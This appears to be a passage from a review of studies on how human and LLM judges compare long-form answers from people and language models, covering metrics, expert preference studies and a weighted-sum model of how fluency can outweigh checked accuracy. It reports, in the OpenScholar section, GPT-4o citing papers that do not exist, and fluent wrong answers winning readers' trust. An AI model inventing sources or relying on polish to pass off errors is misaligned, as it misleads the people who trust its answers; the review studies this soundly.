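| Completeness | 0.41 | 60% |
| Conciseness | 0.17 | 54% |
| Use of examples | 0.12 | 53% |
| Fluency | 0.09 | 52% |
| Factuality | 0.05 | 51% |
| Specificity | 0.04 | 51% |
| Grammar | −0.04 | 49% |
| Relevance | −0.31 | 42% |

On the same assumption, an answer with the highest possible factuality score would beat one with the lowest only 55% of the time, so these preferences would contain almost no information about whether an answer is true.

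The weights should be read with some caution. A language model checked the facts, and its mistakes would push the factuality weight towards zero even if readers did care about accuracy. The negative weight for relevance is odd. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers score high on relevance but lose the preference comparison. Alternatively, the scores for relevance, coherence and completeness may rise and fall together because language models produced all three. A regression can't easily separate the effects of such scores and may give one of them a negative weight to offset the others.

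The regression picked the answer that people preferred in 68.3% of held-out pairs. Used as judges, GPT-4o did so in 69.4%, Llama 4 Scout in 68.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 68.3%, differences small enough to be chance. Giving GPT-4o definitions of the nine qualities raised its rate by less than half a percentage point. These results suggest that the LLM judges offer little beyond a weighted sum of scores, though language models also supplied several of those scores.

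Jahan and colleagues tested the LLM judges for several kinds of bias:

| Test | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular verdicts (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) | 4.7% | 12.2% | 15.3% |
| Change in hit rate after swapping the order of the answers, in points | +0.5 | −1.7 | −2.0 |
| Errors in which the judge chose the longer answer | 248 of 419 | 232 of 431 | 248 of 432 |

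The order test could miss many changed verdicts. If swapping the answers turned 50 right verdicts wrong and 50 wrong verdicts right, the hit rate would stay the same even though 100 verdicts had changed. The length test needs a baseline for how often people preferred the shorter answer. If they preferred it in most pairs, even an unbiased judge would make most of its errors by choosing the longer one.

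Small changes to the text also lowered GPT-4o's hit rate. When Jahan and colleagues altered answers in ways that had fooled a smaller model, the rate fell by a relative 2.6% after synonym swaps and 10.7% after misspellings. A person judging only content would have ignored most of the misspellings.

### Tests against correctness

If preferences are a poor guide to accuracy, a metric could still score the true answer higher when people prefer the other one. The design of surface metrics gives no reason to expect this, since false sentences that copy the reference's wording score highly, but it can be tested.

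WebGPT's judges separately compared 590 pairs of human and model answers on factuality, based on whether the source documents supported each answer. They rated 441 pairs (75%) as ties on factuality, while 16% of their overall verdicts were ties. So in most cases, something other than factuality decided which answer they preferred.

Xu and colleagues tested the metrics on the remaining 149 pairs. ROUGE picked the better-supported answer 46% of the time, BERTScore 48% and BLEURT 52%. QAFactEval reached 69%, but it had the advantage of using the source documents. It turns phrases from an answer into questions and checks whether answering them from the documents produces the same phrases.

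Krishna and colleagues also asked their volunteers which answer was more factually correct. On 151 decided pairs of human and machine answers, ROUGE gave the volunteers' choice the higher score 40% of the time, BERTScore 39% and BLEURT 33%. But the volunteers weren't experts, and they chose the human answer in 95% of these pairs, so the test mostly shows again that the metrics tended to score the machine's answers higher.

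Xian and colleagues used ratings of correctness and informativeness instead of preferences. Seven language models wrote 5,236 answers, and people rated 2,079 of them with a reference answer beside each one. The table shows rank correlations between the metrics and these ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. It adds ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, to the open-ended ANTIQUE questions and the factual WikiEval ones.

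| | ASQA | ANTIQUE | WikiEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.11 | −0.08 | 0.56 |
| BERTScore | 0.16 | −0.24 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, brief instructions | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

On WikiEval, the surface metrics matched people's preferences slightly better than GPT-4o did. On ASQA, a program that only checked whether the known short answers appeared in the text reached 0.41, almost the same as GPT-4o with brief instructions.

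The negative figures for ANTIQUE show how a metric can mislead when used to compare whole systems. Within each model's answers, BERTScore had almost no relationship with the ratings, with the seven correlations averaging 0.02. The overall figure of −0.24 is lower than any of the seven, so Xian and colleagues probably calculated it over all the answers together. If so, the models that people rated higher tended to get lower BERTScores, possibly because their answers were longer, since BERTScore fell with length in this study.

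Xian and colleagues also compared the metrics with separate ratings of correctness and informativeness on ANTIQUE. The surface metrics again correlated negatively with the ratings. The LLM judges matched people slightly better on informativeness than on correctness, which Xian and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of spotting factual errors.

The most specialised test, by Cho, Osvaldo and colleagues (2026) in *Large language models in materials science*, used 20 questions about making graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon. One expert wrote the reference answers and two others reviewed them until all three agreed. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Qwen model each answered the questions twice, once with passages from 300 research papers and once without. Nine experts, three per answer, then scored the answers from 0 to 10 without knowing their source.

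| | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6.41 | 1.89 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 6.00 | 2.24 |
| BERTScore | 5.89 | 0.70 |
| RAGAS factual correctness | 3.76 | 2.38 |

BERTScore's average is close to the experts', but this is no evidence that it gives better answers higher scores. A program that gave every answer 6 would have a similar average. BERTScore nearly did this, and only 24% of the experts' scores fell within one standard deviation of its mean.

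RAGAS, which uses a language model to split texts into separate claims and compare them, gave much lower scores than the experts but showed almost the same improvement when Gemini and Qwen had the research papers. The experts' average scores rose by 0.55 points for Gemini and 1.00 for Qwen, and RAGAS's rose by 0.52 and 1.03. GPT-4o, used as a judge, wrongly scored Gemini higher without the papers than with them.

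Cho and colleagues take this as a reason to use RAGAS for comparing systems, but their sample is very small for that conclusion. With 20 answers per system and a standard deviation of 1.89, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.6 points between two equally good systems, if the scores are independent. Gemini's gain of 0.55 is smaller than that, so both RAGAS's close match with the experts and GPT-4o's mistake may be due to chance.

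## Why studies disagree on whether GPT-4 or people answer better

Two teams asked experts to compare people's long answers with those of OpenAI's models and got opposite results. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024), who built a dataset called HaluQuestQA, found that experts preferred GPT-4's answer to a Reddit user's in 81% of pairs. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, found that experts preferred GPT-4o's answer to a researcher's in 32% of pairs, and the researcher's in 54%. But experts preferred GPT-4o's answer in 70% of pairs when the model was part of a system that finds and cites papers. In the SciDQA comparison, the human-written answers had a narrow lead.

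| | SciDQA | HaluQuestQA | OpenScholar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 28, each about one machine-learning paper | 698 from a Reddit forum for simple explanations | 108 about recent research, each needing several papers |
| Human writers | One of the dataset's authors | Reddit users | 12 PhD students and postdocs |
| Time per human answer | Not reported | Unknown | 56 minutes on average |
| What the model could read | Presumably the full paper | Nothing | Nothing, or passages from a search of 45 million papers |
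| Judges | The dataset's authors | Three people with relevant degrees in each of seven fields | 16 researchers |
| Reference answer shown | Yes | No | No |
| Ties | Allowed, as was "neither acceptable" | None reported | Allowed |
| Model won | 21% | 81% | 32% without papers, 70% with them |
| Human won | 29% | 19% | 54% without papers, 23% with them |
| Model's share of decided pairs | 43% | 81% | 37% without papers, 75% with them |

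The last row leaves out ties and rejected pairs, which makes the studies easier to compare. SciDQA's 43% has a wide confidence interval, from about 18% to 71%. This range includes the 37% for GPT-4o without papers, so chance could explain the difference between those two results. It includes neither of the two high figures, so the other gaps need a different explanation.

The OpenScholar figures come from the 2024 preprint. *Nature* published the study in February 2026 with almost the same win rates, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* (2026). The headline somewhat overstates the result, because the PhD students and postdocs spent about an hour on each answer and wrote a few hundred words, while a literature review for a thesis can take months.

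### What the models had to beat

Sachdeva and colleagues took questions posted on "Explain Like I'm Five" between November 2022 and March 2023, after GPT-4's training data ended. For each question they used the highest-voted answer, provided it had at least 50 words, and asked GPT-4 for an answer of similar length. The judges marked every faulty passage in both answers, sorted the faults into five types, explained what was wrong and chose the better answer.

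| Type of error | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question misconception | The question assumes something false | A question about how prisoners build muscle assumes that prison food is always bad |
| Factuality | The answer states something false | A Reddit user calls uranium "a fairly rare element" |
| Relevance | Part of the answer doesn't help | An answer about why people avoid discussing wages ends by urging everyone to discuss them |
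| Completeness | Something important is missing | An answer says that copyright "protects content" but not how many kinds of work that covers |
| References | An example, analogy or link is unhelpful | An answer compares extra internet data to the weight of an envelope |

Human and GPT-4 answers both scored well on factuality and relevance and badly on completeness and references. GPT-4 invented some of its web links, and people wandered off topic. Misconceptions were most common in technology and economics, where about 40% of the questions contained one.

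GPT-4 also had the higher overall score in every field, but this result is partly circular because Sachdeva and colleagues calculated the score by adding the judges' preference to four error scores. If all five parts count equally, the 61-point gap in preferences is enough to put GPT-4 about 12 points ahead, even if GPT-4 and the human writers made the same number of errors.

Reddit answers are fairly easy to beat. The writers were volunteers, and some may have spent only a minute or two on an answer. The highest-voted answer isn't necessarily the best one, since votes only weakly predicted which answers Xu and colleagues' experts chose.

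Asai and colleagues used much stronger human writers, who had at least three years of research experience and several publications. They could use any search engine but no language model. They also had the advantage of writing the questions themselves, so they could ask about research they already knew. SciDQA's writer had to answer other people's questions, often about papers outside their own field.

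The difference between Reddit users and researchers probably explains a good part of the gap between 81% and 32%, but these studies can't show how much because their questions, judges and models also differed.

### Access to papers

In one comparison, Asai and colleagues kept most of the design the same. They ran three systems on the same 108 questions and compared each with the same human answers. The first system was GPT-4o alone. The other two used OpenScholar, which searches for relevant passages, drafts an answer, comments on the draft, searches again if something is missing, revises the answer and checks its citations. One version ran on GPT-4o and the other on a far smaller model with 8 billion parameters.

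The judges also rated every answer from 1 to 5 for organisation, coverage and relevance. The table gives each system's average rating minus the average for the human answers it was compared with, followed by the verdicts.

| | Organisation | Coverage | Relevance | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| OpenScholar, small model | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.4 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
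| OpenScholar, GPT-4o | +0.8 | +0.9 | 0.0 | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

GPT-4o alone wrote better-organised answers than the researchers, but the judges still preferred the researchers' answers. Asai and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4o's limited coverage, and the small model's results support that explanation. Its answers were less organised and less relevant than the researchers', but they covered more, and the judges preferred them. If the judges had weighted organisation, coverage and relevance equally, GPT-4o alone would have scored very slightly above the researchers, and the small model would have tied with them. The judges must therefore have given coverage more weight, or also cared about something the three ratings missed.

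Invented citations could explain some of the disagreement. When Asai and colleagues checked the papers that GPT-4o cited from memory, 79% of those in computer science and 95% of those in biomedicine did not exist. The preprint's abstract gives the range as 78–90%, as does Nature Asia's press release, *Computer science* (2026). They found no invented papers in OpenScholar's answers with the small model. But judges spent about five minutes on each pair, too little time to look up many references. In a sample of 59 written explanations, judges gave coverage as a key factor in 29% and citations in only 9%. The sample wasn't limited to comparisons with GPT-4o alone, so invented papers may have mattered more in those comparisons.

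Access to papers seems to have mattered more than the strength of the model, since the small model beat the researchers when it had papers and GPT-4o lost to them when it didn't. The rounds of revision may also explain some of the improvement. Asai and colleagues tested this on a separate set of 100 computer-science questions, marking the answers against lists of points a good answer should contain. Removing the self-criticism step lowered the GPT-4o version's score from 57.7 to 55.1. GPT-4o alone scored 45.0, so most of the gain came from other parts of the system.

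GPT-4 also answered without source documents in HaluQuestQA, yet it won easily. Most of those questions were about everyday matters such as copyright or internet speeds, which its training data covered many times. The questions from Asai and colleagues' writers were about recent research, and a model can't answer many of them from memory.

### Length

OpenScholar's answers were 2.4 times as long as the researchers' for the GPT-4o version and 2.0 times as long for the small model. Times Higher Education gives different averages from the *Nature* version, 1,447 and 706 words against 424 for people. Either way, judges who value coverage might simply have rewarded the longer answer. They may also have guessed from the length which answer came from a model.

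Asai and colleagues therefore picked 50 questions at random and had GPT-4o summarise its OpenScholar answers in under 300 words. The summaries averaged 333 words. They won or tied in 75% of comparisons, so the human answers won 25%, barely more than the 23% they had won against the full-length answers. With only 50 questions, the true figure for the human answers could be anywhere from about 15% to 39%. Still, if length had been the main reason for OpenScholar's success, the human answers should have won far more often against the summaries.

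In this test, the summaries averaged 4.6 for coverage, while the full answers had averaged 4.4, even though a summary can't cover more than the text it summarises. The 50 questions may have been easier, or different people may have done the judging. Judges may also give higher coverage ratings when they can quickly see what an answer covers, in which case the rating partly measures good writing.

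Length doesn't explain HaluQuestQA's result either, because GPT-4 was told to match the length of each Reddit answer. Both sets of answers averaged about 100 words.

### Subjects and types of question

GPT-4's lead in HaluQuestQA was smallest in the natural sciences. The last column of the table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, for the roughly 15% of pairs that more than one judge saw.

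| Field | Pairs | GPT-4 preferred | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 94 | 67% | 0.01 |
| Biology | 110 | 75% | 0.36 |
| Chemistry | 96 | 78% | 0.20 |
| Technology | 110 | 84% | 0.53 |
| Law | 86 | 84% | 0.59 |
| Economics | 110 | 86% | 0.31 |
| History | 92 | 91% | 0.52 |

Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 struggles with scientific questions that need advanced reasoning, while history and law depend more on facts it could memorise. Another possible explanation is that the physics judges were unreliable, which would pull any percentage towards 50%. They agreed with each other no more often than chance would predict. If they had in effect guessed on half of the pairs, a true preference of 84% would have appeared as 67%. The agreement figures are rough, though, because agreement was measured on only 15% of the physics pairs, or about 14.

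The history result is a reversal, since history was the field in which Xu and colleagues' experts liked GPT-3 least. GPT-4 is a much better model, but it was also compared with weaker human answers. Few of the human answers in HaluQuestQA can have been as long as the history answers in the earlier study, and people who write several hundred words on a historical question have usually put some work into it.

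The result also depends on the type of question. Rodrigues, Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the quality of automatic-generated short answers using GPT-4*, used 738 open-ended questions in biology, physics and earth science, each with eight answers by people and two by GPT-4. They sorted the questions with Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies tasks by the kind of thinking required, from remembering a fact to creating something new. GPT-4 did better than people overall, but not on questions that called for remembering or creating.

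The result for remembering fits Singh and colleagues' impression that SciDQA's ties came from simpler questions. Rodrigues and colleagues interpret the result for creating as a sign of weakness in GPT-4's creativity.

In *Can GPT4 Answer Educational Tests?* (2024), the same team reports that GPT-4 did better as questions became harder. This seems to contradict SciDQA, where both people and GPT-4 tended to fail on complex questions, but difficulty has a different meaning in the two studies. Rodrigues and colleagues measured it with item response theory, a statistical method that infers how hard a question is from how well respondents do on it. If most respondents were people, the hardest questions were the ones people answered worst, so GPT-4's lead would grow with difficulty even if the quality of its answers stayed the same.

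### Newer models against experts

Recent studies have compared models much better than GPT-4 with stronger human writers. The most informative is *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), in which 16 professors of contract law wrote answers to questions that students might ask in office hours. The professors then compared their colleagues' answers with those of two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. NotebookLM could look things up in the professors' own textbook. Without knowing who had written which answer, the professors picked the one they would rather give a student, and they couldn't call a tie.

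In 2,918 comparisons, the professors preferred the AI answer about 75% of the time, and each of them chose it at least 56% of the time. They flagged 12.1% of their colleagues' answers and 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to a student's learning.

Access to the textbook made little difference. NotebookLM won only 40% of its comparisons with Gemini, and 42% on questions whose answer was in the textbook. GPT-4o, by contrast, improved with OpenScholar. Introductory contract law is well covered in any large collection of text, so Gemini's training data probably already included most of it.

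Salinas and colleagues also tested whether style could explain the preference. They measured seven features of the answers, including length, readability and confidence of tone, and used them to predict the verdicts. Only length was clearly associated with a higher win rate. The AI answers won more often than the seven features predicted, which they take as a sign that content mattered as well. That is plausible, but counts of words and phrases are a crude measure of style, and some of the unexplained advantage could be due to better writing.

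For questions about research papers, the closest newer counterpart to SciDQA is *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026). Researchers in South Africa gave GPT-5 and three other models the full text of 24 papers relevant to whether a virus causes breast cancer. Three experts answered the same questions about each paper. For 75 questions that called for a written answer, GPT-5 scored how much the content of each pair of answers overlapped, but nobody chose between the answers. The models' answers overlapped with an expert's about as much as two experts' answers overlapped with each other.

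Like any score based on a reference, this one gives no credit for correct points that the experts missed, so the researchers also compared the answers by hand with the three expert answers combined. GPT-5 left out 67 points that the experts had included but added 62 that none of them had, all supported by the papers. By this count, GPT-5 nearly matched the three experts combined, though the count doesn't show which points mattered most. The models were weaker at judging a paper's methods and at spotting contradictions in it.

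In medicine, extra time doesn't seem to have been enough to put people ahead. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test in which physicians wrote responses to health questions with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's responses higher on every criterion. OpenAI was testing its own product and gives few details, so this is weaker evidence than the law study. The physicians also may not have spent much time on their responses, even though they were allowed to.

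### No single human level

The "human level" that models are often said to reach or pass in results like these depends on which people they are compared with. In the law study, the professors all taught the same subject from the same textbook, but their individual win rates against the AI systems ranged from 3% to 51%. A study with only one of them as its human writer, as in SciDQA, could have found that AI nearly always beats a law professor or that the two are evenly matched.

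The answer also depends on how researchers group people. Rodrigues and colleagues conclude in one paper that GPT-4 outperformed both native and non-native English speakers, and in the other that it outperformed non-native speakers but only matched native ones. The two papers seem to use the same data, since 738 questions with ten answers each make the 7,380 items the second paper reports.

With eight human answers per question, a researcher could also compare GPT-4 with a typical person or with the best of the eight, which is a much harder test. A ninth person of the same ability would beat any one of the eight half the time, but would write the best of the nine answers only one time in nine, or 11%. A model could therefore beat the average person comfortably and still lose to the best of the eight on most questions.

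The same human answers can get quite different ratings depending on what the judge reads beside them. Asai and colleagues report each system's ratings and how far they were above or below those of the human answers. Subtracting that difference from the system's rating gives the human rating in each comparison.

| System in the comparison | Human organisation | Human coverage | Human answers rated useful |
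|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 4.2 | 4.3 | 84% |
| OpenScholar, small model | 4.1 | 3.6 | 63% |
| OpenScholar, GPT-4o | 3.7 | 3.5 | 58% |

The researchers' answers were the same in every comparison. Some of the variation may have come from different judges handling different comparisons, but the pattern is what one would expect if judges rate an answer lower after seeing a fuller one. An answer that covers four important papers looks less thorough next to one that covers ten than next to one that covers two.

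Scoring answers against a fixed list of criteria avoids this problem, but the result still depends on which model is tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports scores on HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI test that uses criteria written by physicians. Physicians' responses scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and a version of ChatGPT built for clinicians scored 59.0. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same as the physicians, at 43.8, and Grok 4.20 scored well below them, at 36.1. The physicians' low score suggests that the criteria require more than a doctor would normally write, which favours models that cover every point.

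## How a judge can prefer the less accurate answer

Most comparisons of human and GPT-4 answers report which answer judges preferred, but even judges who care about accuracy can prefer the less accurate one. A judge can see in seconds that an answer is fluent, long, detailed and full of citations. But to check whether a cited paper supports a claim, the judge has to open the paper, find the passage and understand it, and a 300-word answer may contain a dozen claims.

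Readers rarely check references. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants used their mouse to check the references in only 193 of the 1,976 chatbot answers that had any (9.8%). When they checked references that were random, they trusted the answer no more than one with no references. Checking therefore seems to stop random references from raising trust, although some participants may have checked because they already had doubts.

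### A weighted-sum model

A simple model shows how this can reverse a verdict. Suppose each answer has an accuracy *a* and a style *s*, both out of 10, where style covers everything a judge can see at once. A judge who checks thoroughly perceives the true accuracy. A judge who can't check at all guesses it from the style, because a well-written answer looks more reliable. If *r* is the extent to which the judge can check, from 0 to 1, the perceived accuracy is

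$$p = r\,a + (1-r)\,s$$

The judge's overall score is a weighted sum of perceived accuracy and style, where *v* is how much the judge cares about accuracy, also from 0 to 1:

$$V = v\,p + (1-v)\,s = v r\,a + (1 - v r)\,s$$

True accuracy therefore has a weight of *vr*, which falls as checking gets harder, even if the judge cares just as much about accuracy.

The earlier question was why a team left out drone photographs taken at dusk. One answer correctly explains in two clumsy sentences that long exposures had blurred them, and gets 9 for accuracy and 5 for style. The other gives the wrong reason, rain on the lens, in a clear, well-organised paragraph. It still gets 4 for accuracy because the rest of it is true, and it gets 8 for style. The table shows the scores from judges who all care a lot about accuracy (*v* = 0.8).

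| Judge | *r* | Weight on true accuracy | Correct answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with the paper and plenty of time | 0.90 | 0.72 | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| Expert in a nearby field, in a hurry | 0.50 | 0.40 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Non-expert without the paper | 0.25 | 0.20 | 5.8 | 7.2 |

The non-expert prefers the false answer. Telling this judge to consider nothing but accuracy (*v* = 1) wouldn't help, because the false answer would still win by 7.0 to 6.0. In general, if the correct answer leads by Δ*a* on accuracy and trails by Δ*s* on style, it wins only if

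$$v r > \frac{\Delta s}{\Delta a + \Delta s}$$

Here the right-hand side is 3/8, so a judge with *v* = 0.8 needs an *r* above 0.47.

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) fitted a more elaborate weighted sum to about 115,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. In their model, the value of a response depends on its accuracy, on 13 features such as length, headings, tables and emoji, and on which language model wrote it. Users valued accuracy more than any other attribute, but its weight varied between prompts and users.

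This seems to contradict Jahan and colleagues, who found that factuality had almost no weight. Most of the preferences they studied came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, while Arena users choose directly between two responses. The studies also scored accuracy differently. Fradkin and colleagues used a language model that was given only the prompt and the response, so it may have missed the same plausible errors as the users. Their result is good evidence that people value answers that look accurate, but it doesn't show how often people recognise accurate answers.

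Fradkin and colleagues also simulated a service that picks whichever of ten models' responses a particular user would like best. It won a predicted 65% of comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user. But the models it picked averaged 63 on an index of knowledge, reasoning and coding tests, compared with 70 for Gemini. Giving people the responses they prefer can therefore mean using models that do worse on tests with known answers.

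### Programmers who could run the code

Programming answers are unusually easy to check because a reader can often run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) first checked 517 ChatGPT answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. The answers came from the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They compared these with the accepted human answers, documentation and other sources, and found errors in 52% of the ChatGPT answers.

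They then gave 12 programmers, 11 of them students, 20 minutes to judge pairs of human and ChatGPT answers. The pairs came from eight of the questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. The programmers didn't know which answer was which. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but they couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the question.

All the participants tested code from at least one answer, yet they failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers. In later interviews, seven said ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations had convinced them, and six said they lacked the expertise. Kabir and colleagues observed that people often missed errors when checking meant running a program or reading long documentation. Participants got through about five questions each, which left about four minutes for each pair of answers.

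The programmers preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so a person choosing its answers at random would have picked a wrong one about 63% of the time. The programmers preferred a ChatGPT answer only about 20 times, so the difference between 63% and 77% could easily be chance and is weak evidence that they preferred answers because of their errors.

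It is more useful to count how often participants preferred an incorrect ChatGPT answer. If they covered the eight questions evenly, about 35 of their 56 pairs contained one, and they preferred it in about 15 of those, or 43%. Later models make far fewer programming errors than GPT-3.5, but the remaining errors aren't necessarily easier to spot.

### Medical answers and readers' trust

Patients usually can't test a medical answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, which the researchers sorted into high-accuracy (56%) and low-accuracy (44%) groups.

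In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. The answers came at random from three sets of 30, one written by doctors, one from the high-accuracy group and one from the low-accuracy group.

| | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader understood the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
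| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Readers who called it valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Average length in words | 47 | 44 | 40 |

Readers trusted GPT-3's low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' answers. Clarity may explain this, because readers found both groups of GPT-3 answers easier to understand than the doctors' answers. Some of the doctors seem to have typed in a hurry, and one reply about taping fingers contains several spelling mistakes. Length can't explain the result, since GPT-3's answers were slightly shorter.

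An answer could be labelled low-accuracy even if no physician had called it wrong, for example if three rated it "maybe" accurate and one rated it accurate. The physicians also knew they were rating AI answers. In a follow-up test, physicians who knew the source rated GPT-3's answers below the doctors', while those who didn't know found no significant difference. Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been as good as the doctors'. The study is stronger evidence that readers hardly noticed differences in accuracy among GPT-3's answers than that they trusted dangerous advice.

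### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of explanations directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They had 179 people read answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and others with only a statement of how sure the model was.

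People had more confidence in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it didn't. But the extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, people who saw long explanations had more confidence in the correct one 54% of the time, compared with 57% without any explanation and 50% for guessing.

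These figures are low partly because, by design, the explanations expressed high, medium or low confidence regardless of how likely the model was to be right. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, people could still tell right answers from wrong ones only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 75% to 78% using the models' internal probabilities.

Readers in the experiment had little chance to check the answers, because most had no special knowledge of the subjects and those who saw trivia questions were told not to look the answers up. Steyvers and colleagues also leave open whether the result holds for long answers to open-ended questions.

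### Citations

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of citations does not affect judges' preferences the way length does, although more citations might be expected to make an answer look better supported. The study analysed 12,249 human choices between cited answers on SciArena and 169 from a similar dataset, ResearchQA. Judges in both could look at the cited sources. The table shows how the chance of winning changed, in percentage points, when an answer's lead on one feature grew by one standard deviation and the other features stayed the same.

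| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Citations spread over more sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatches between the text and the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 |
| Greater length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

People preferred a wider range of sources but fewer citations overall. They also penalised mismatches, such as a citation numbered 7 when the reference list has no item 7. Readers can spot this without opening the cited papers, which fits the idea that judges respond to what is easy to check.

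Hou and colleagues stress that these are correlations. The ResearchQA figures are especially hard to interpret because every comparison was between the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If people preferred one model for other reasons, the way it cited sources could look like a cause of that preference.

An experiment with four LLM judges gives clearer evidence about cause. Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left its text unchanged. When they put in wrong publication years or scrambled the words in the titles, the judges' preference for that answer fell by 5.9 to 20.1 points. When they swapped the web addresses, so that titles linked to the wrong papers, it fell by only 2.0 to 4.0 points. A wrong link is a serious fault for anyone verifying a claim, but these judges could not open the links.

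### When presentation and correctness conflict

In most pairs, the more accurate answer may also be better presented, in which case a judge's choice doesn't reveal which quality mattered. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs in which accuracy and presentation favour different answers. On their website, a user submits a dataset and a question, two AI agents each write a full report, and the user picks one without knowing which models wrote them. The reports average 13 pages, so checking both thoroughly would take a long time.

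Sun and colleagues collected 2,038 user votes on pairs of reports and had three LLM judges compare the reports in 500 of the pairs. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of the 37 pairs (41%), while each judge chose it in 25 to 29 (68% to 78%). In one pair, two judges praised a report for not treating the lack of a significant difference as proof that two things were equal. The user preferred the other report, which had stronger charts.

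The comparison between people and LLM judges is partly circular, because the judges themselves decided which report was more correct and could be expected to favour it. The judges may also have been wrong, and the users knew more about what they needed from their own data. With 37 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for how often users chose the more correct report runs from about 25% to 58%. They may therefore have chosen it half the time, but even then their votes would contain no information about correctness in these pairs.

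Visible material also seems to matter in the rest of the data. Reports with more figures and tables won more often, even after Sun and colleagues controlled for the models that wrote them and seven other features, including length. When users gave reasons, they ticked "more complete" for 61% of the comparisons, "more accurate" for 48% and "better charts" for 32%.

*DR-Arena* (2026) reports a similar disagreement about AI research assistants. Human votes ranked a Claude Opus model above Perplexity's Sonar, while an automated examiner that penalises invented details ranked Sonar higher. *DR-Arena* attributes this to people putting more weight on fluency and presentation. That explanation is based on a qualitative reading of the comparison logs, so it is weaker evidence than the DSArena votes.

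### Why preferring a clear answer isn't simply a bias

Judges often say that accuracy decides their choice. Ten of the 12 programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study named correctness as the main factor, and the experts hired by Xu and colleagues mentioned it far more often than crowd workers did. Judges also don't always prefer the better-written answer. In the OpenScholar study, they preferred researchers' answers to those GPT-4o wrote without access to papers, although GPT-4o's were better organised.

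These reasons are probably sincere, but people can only report the accuracy they perceive. The programmers who said they cared most about correctness still missed 39% of the incorrect answers. In the model, *v* can be close to 1 while *r* is low.

Clarity also makes an explanation more useful, and a study that ignored it would miss much of an answer's value. A reader who misunderstands an accurate answer may end up with a false belief, and one who gives up halfway may learn little. If a doctor's advice is correct but hard to understand, a patient may be better off with a clearer answer that contains a small mistake.

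The weighted sum separates this reasonable preference from the mistake. Style has a total weight of 1 − *vr*, which is the sum of two parts:

$$1 - v r = (1-v) + v(1-r)$$

The term 1 − *v* is the weight the judge wants to give style, and *v*(1 − *r*) is the weight style gets as a substitute for checking. For the non-expert in the example, these weights are 0.2 and 0.6, so three quarters of style's influence comes from guesses about accuracy.

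Guessing accuracy from style can be sensible when a person wrote the answer, because a confused explanation is often a sign that the writer doesn't understand the subject. The link between clear writing and knowledge is much weaker for a language model, which can write fluently about things it gets wrong. In Shekar and colleagues' study, readers understood GPT-3's low-accuracy answers almost as well as its high-accuracy ones (4.48 and 4.58 out of 5), so clarity was very little help in judging which were accurate.

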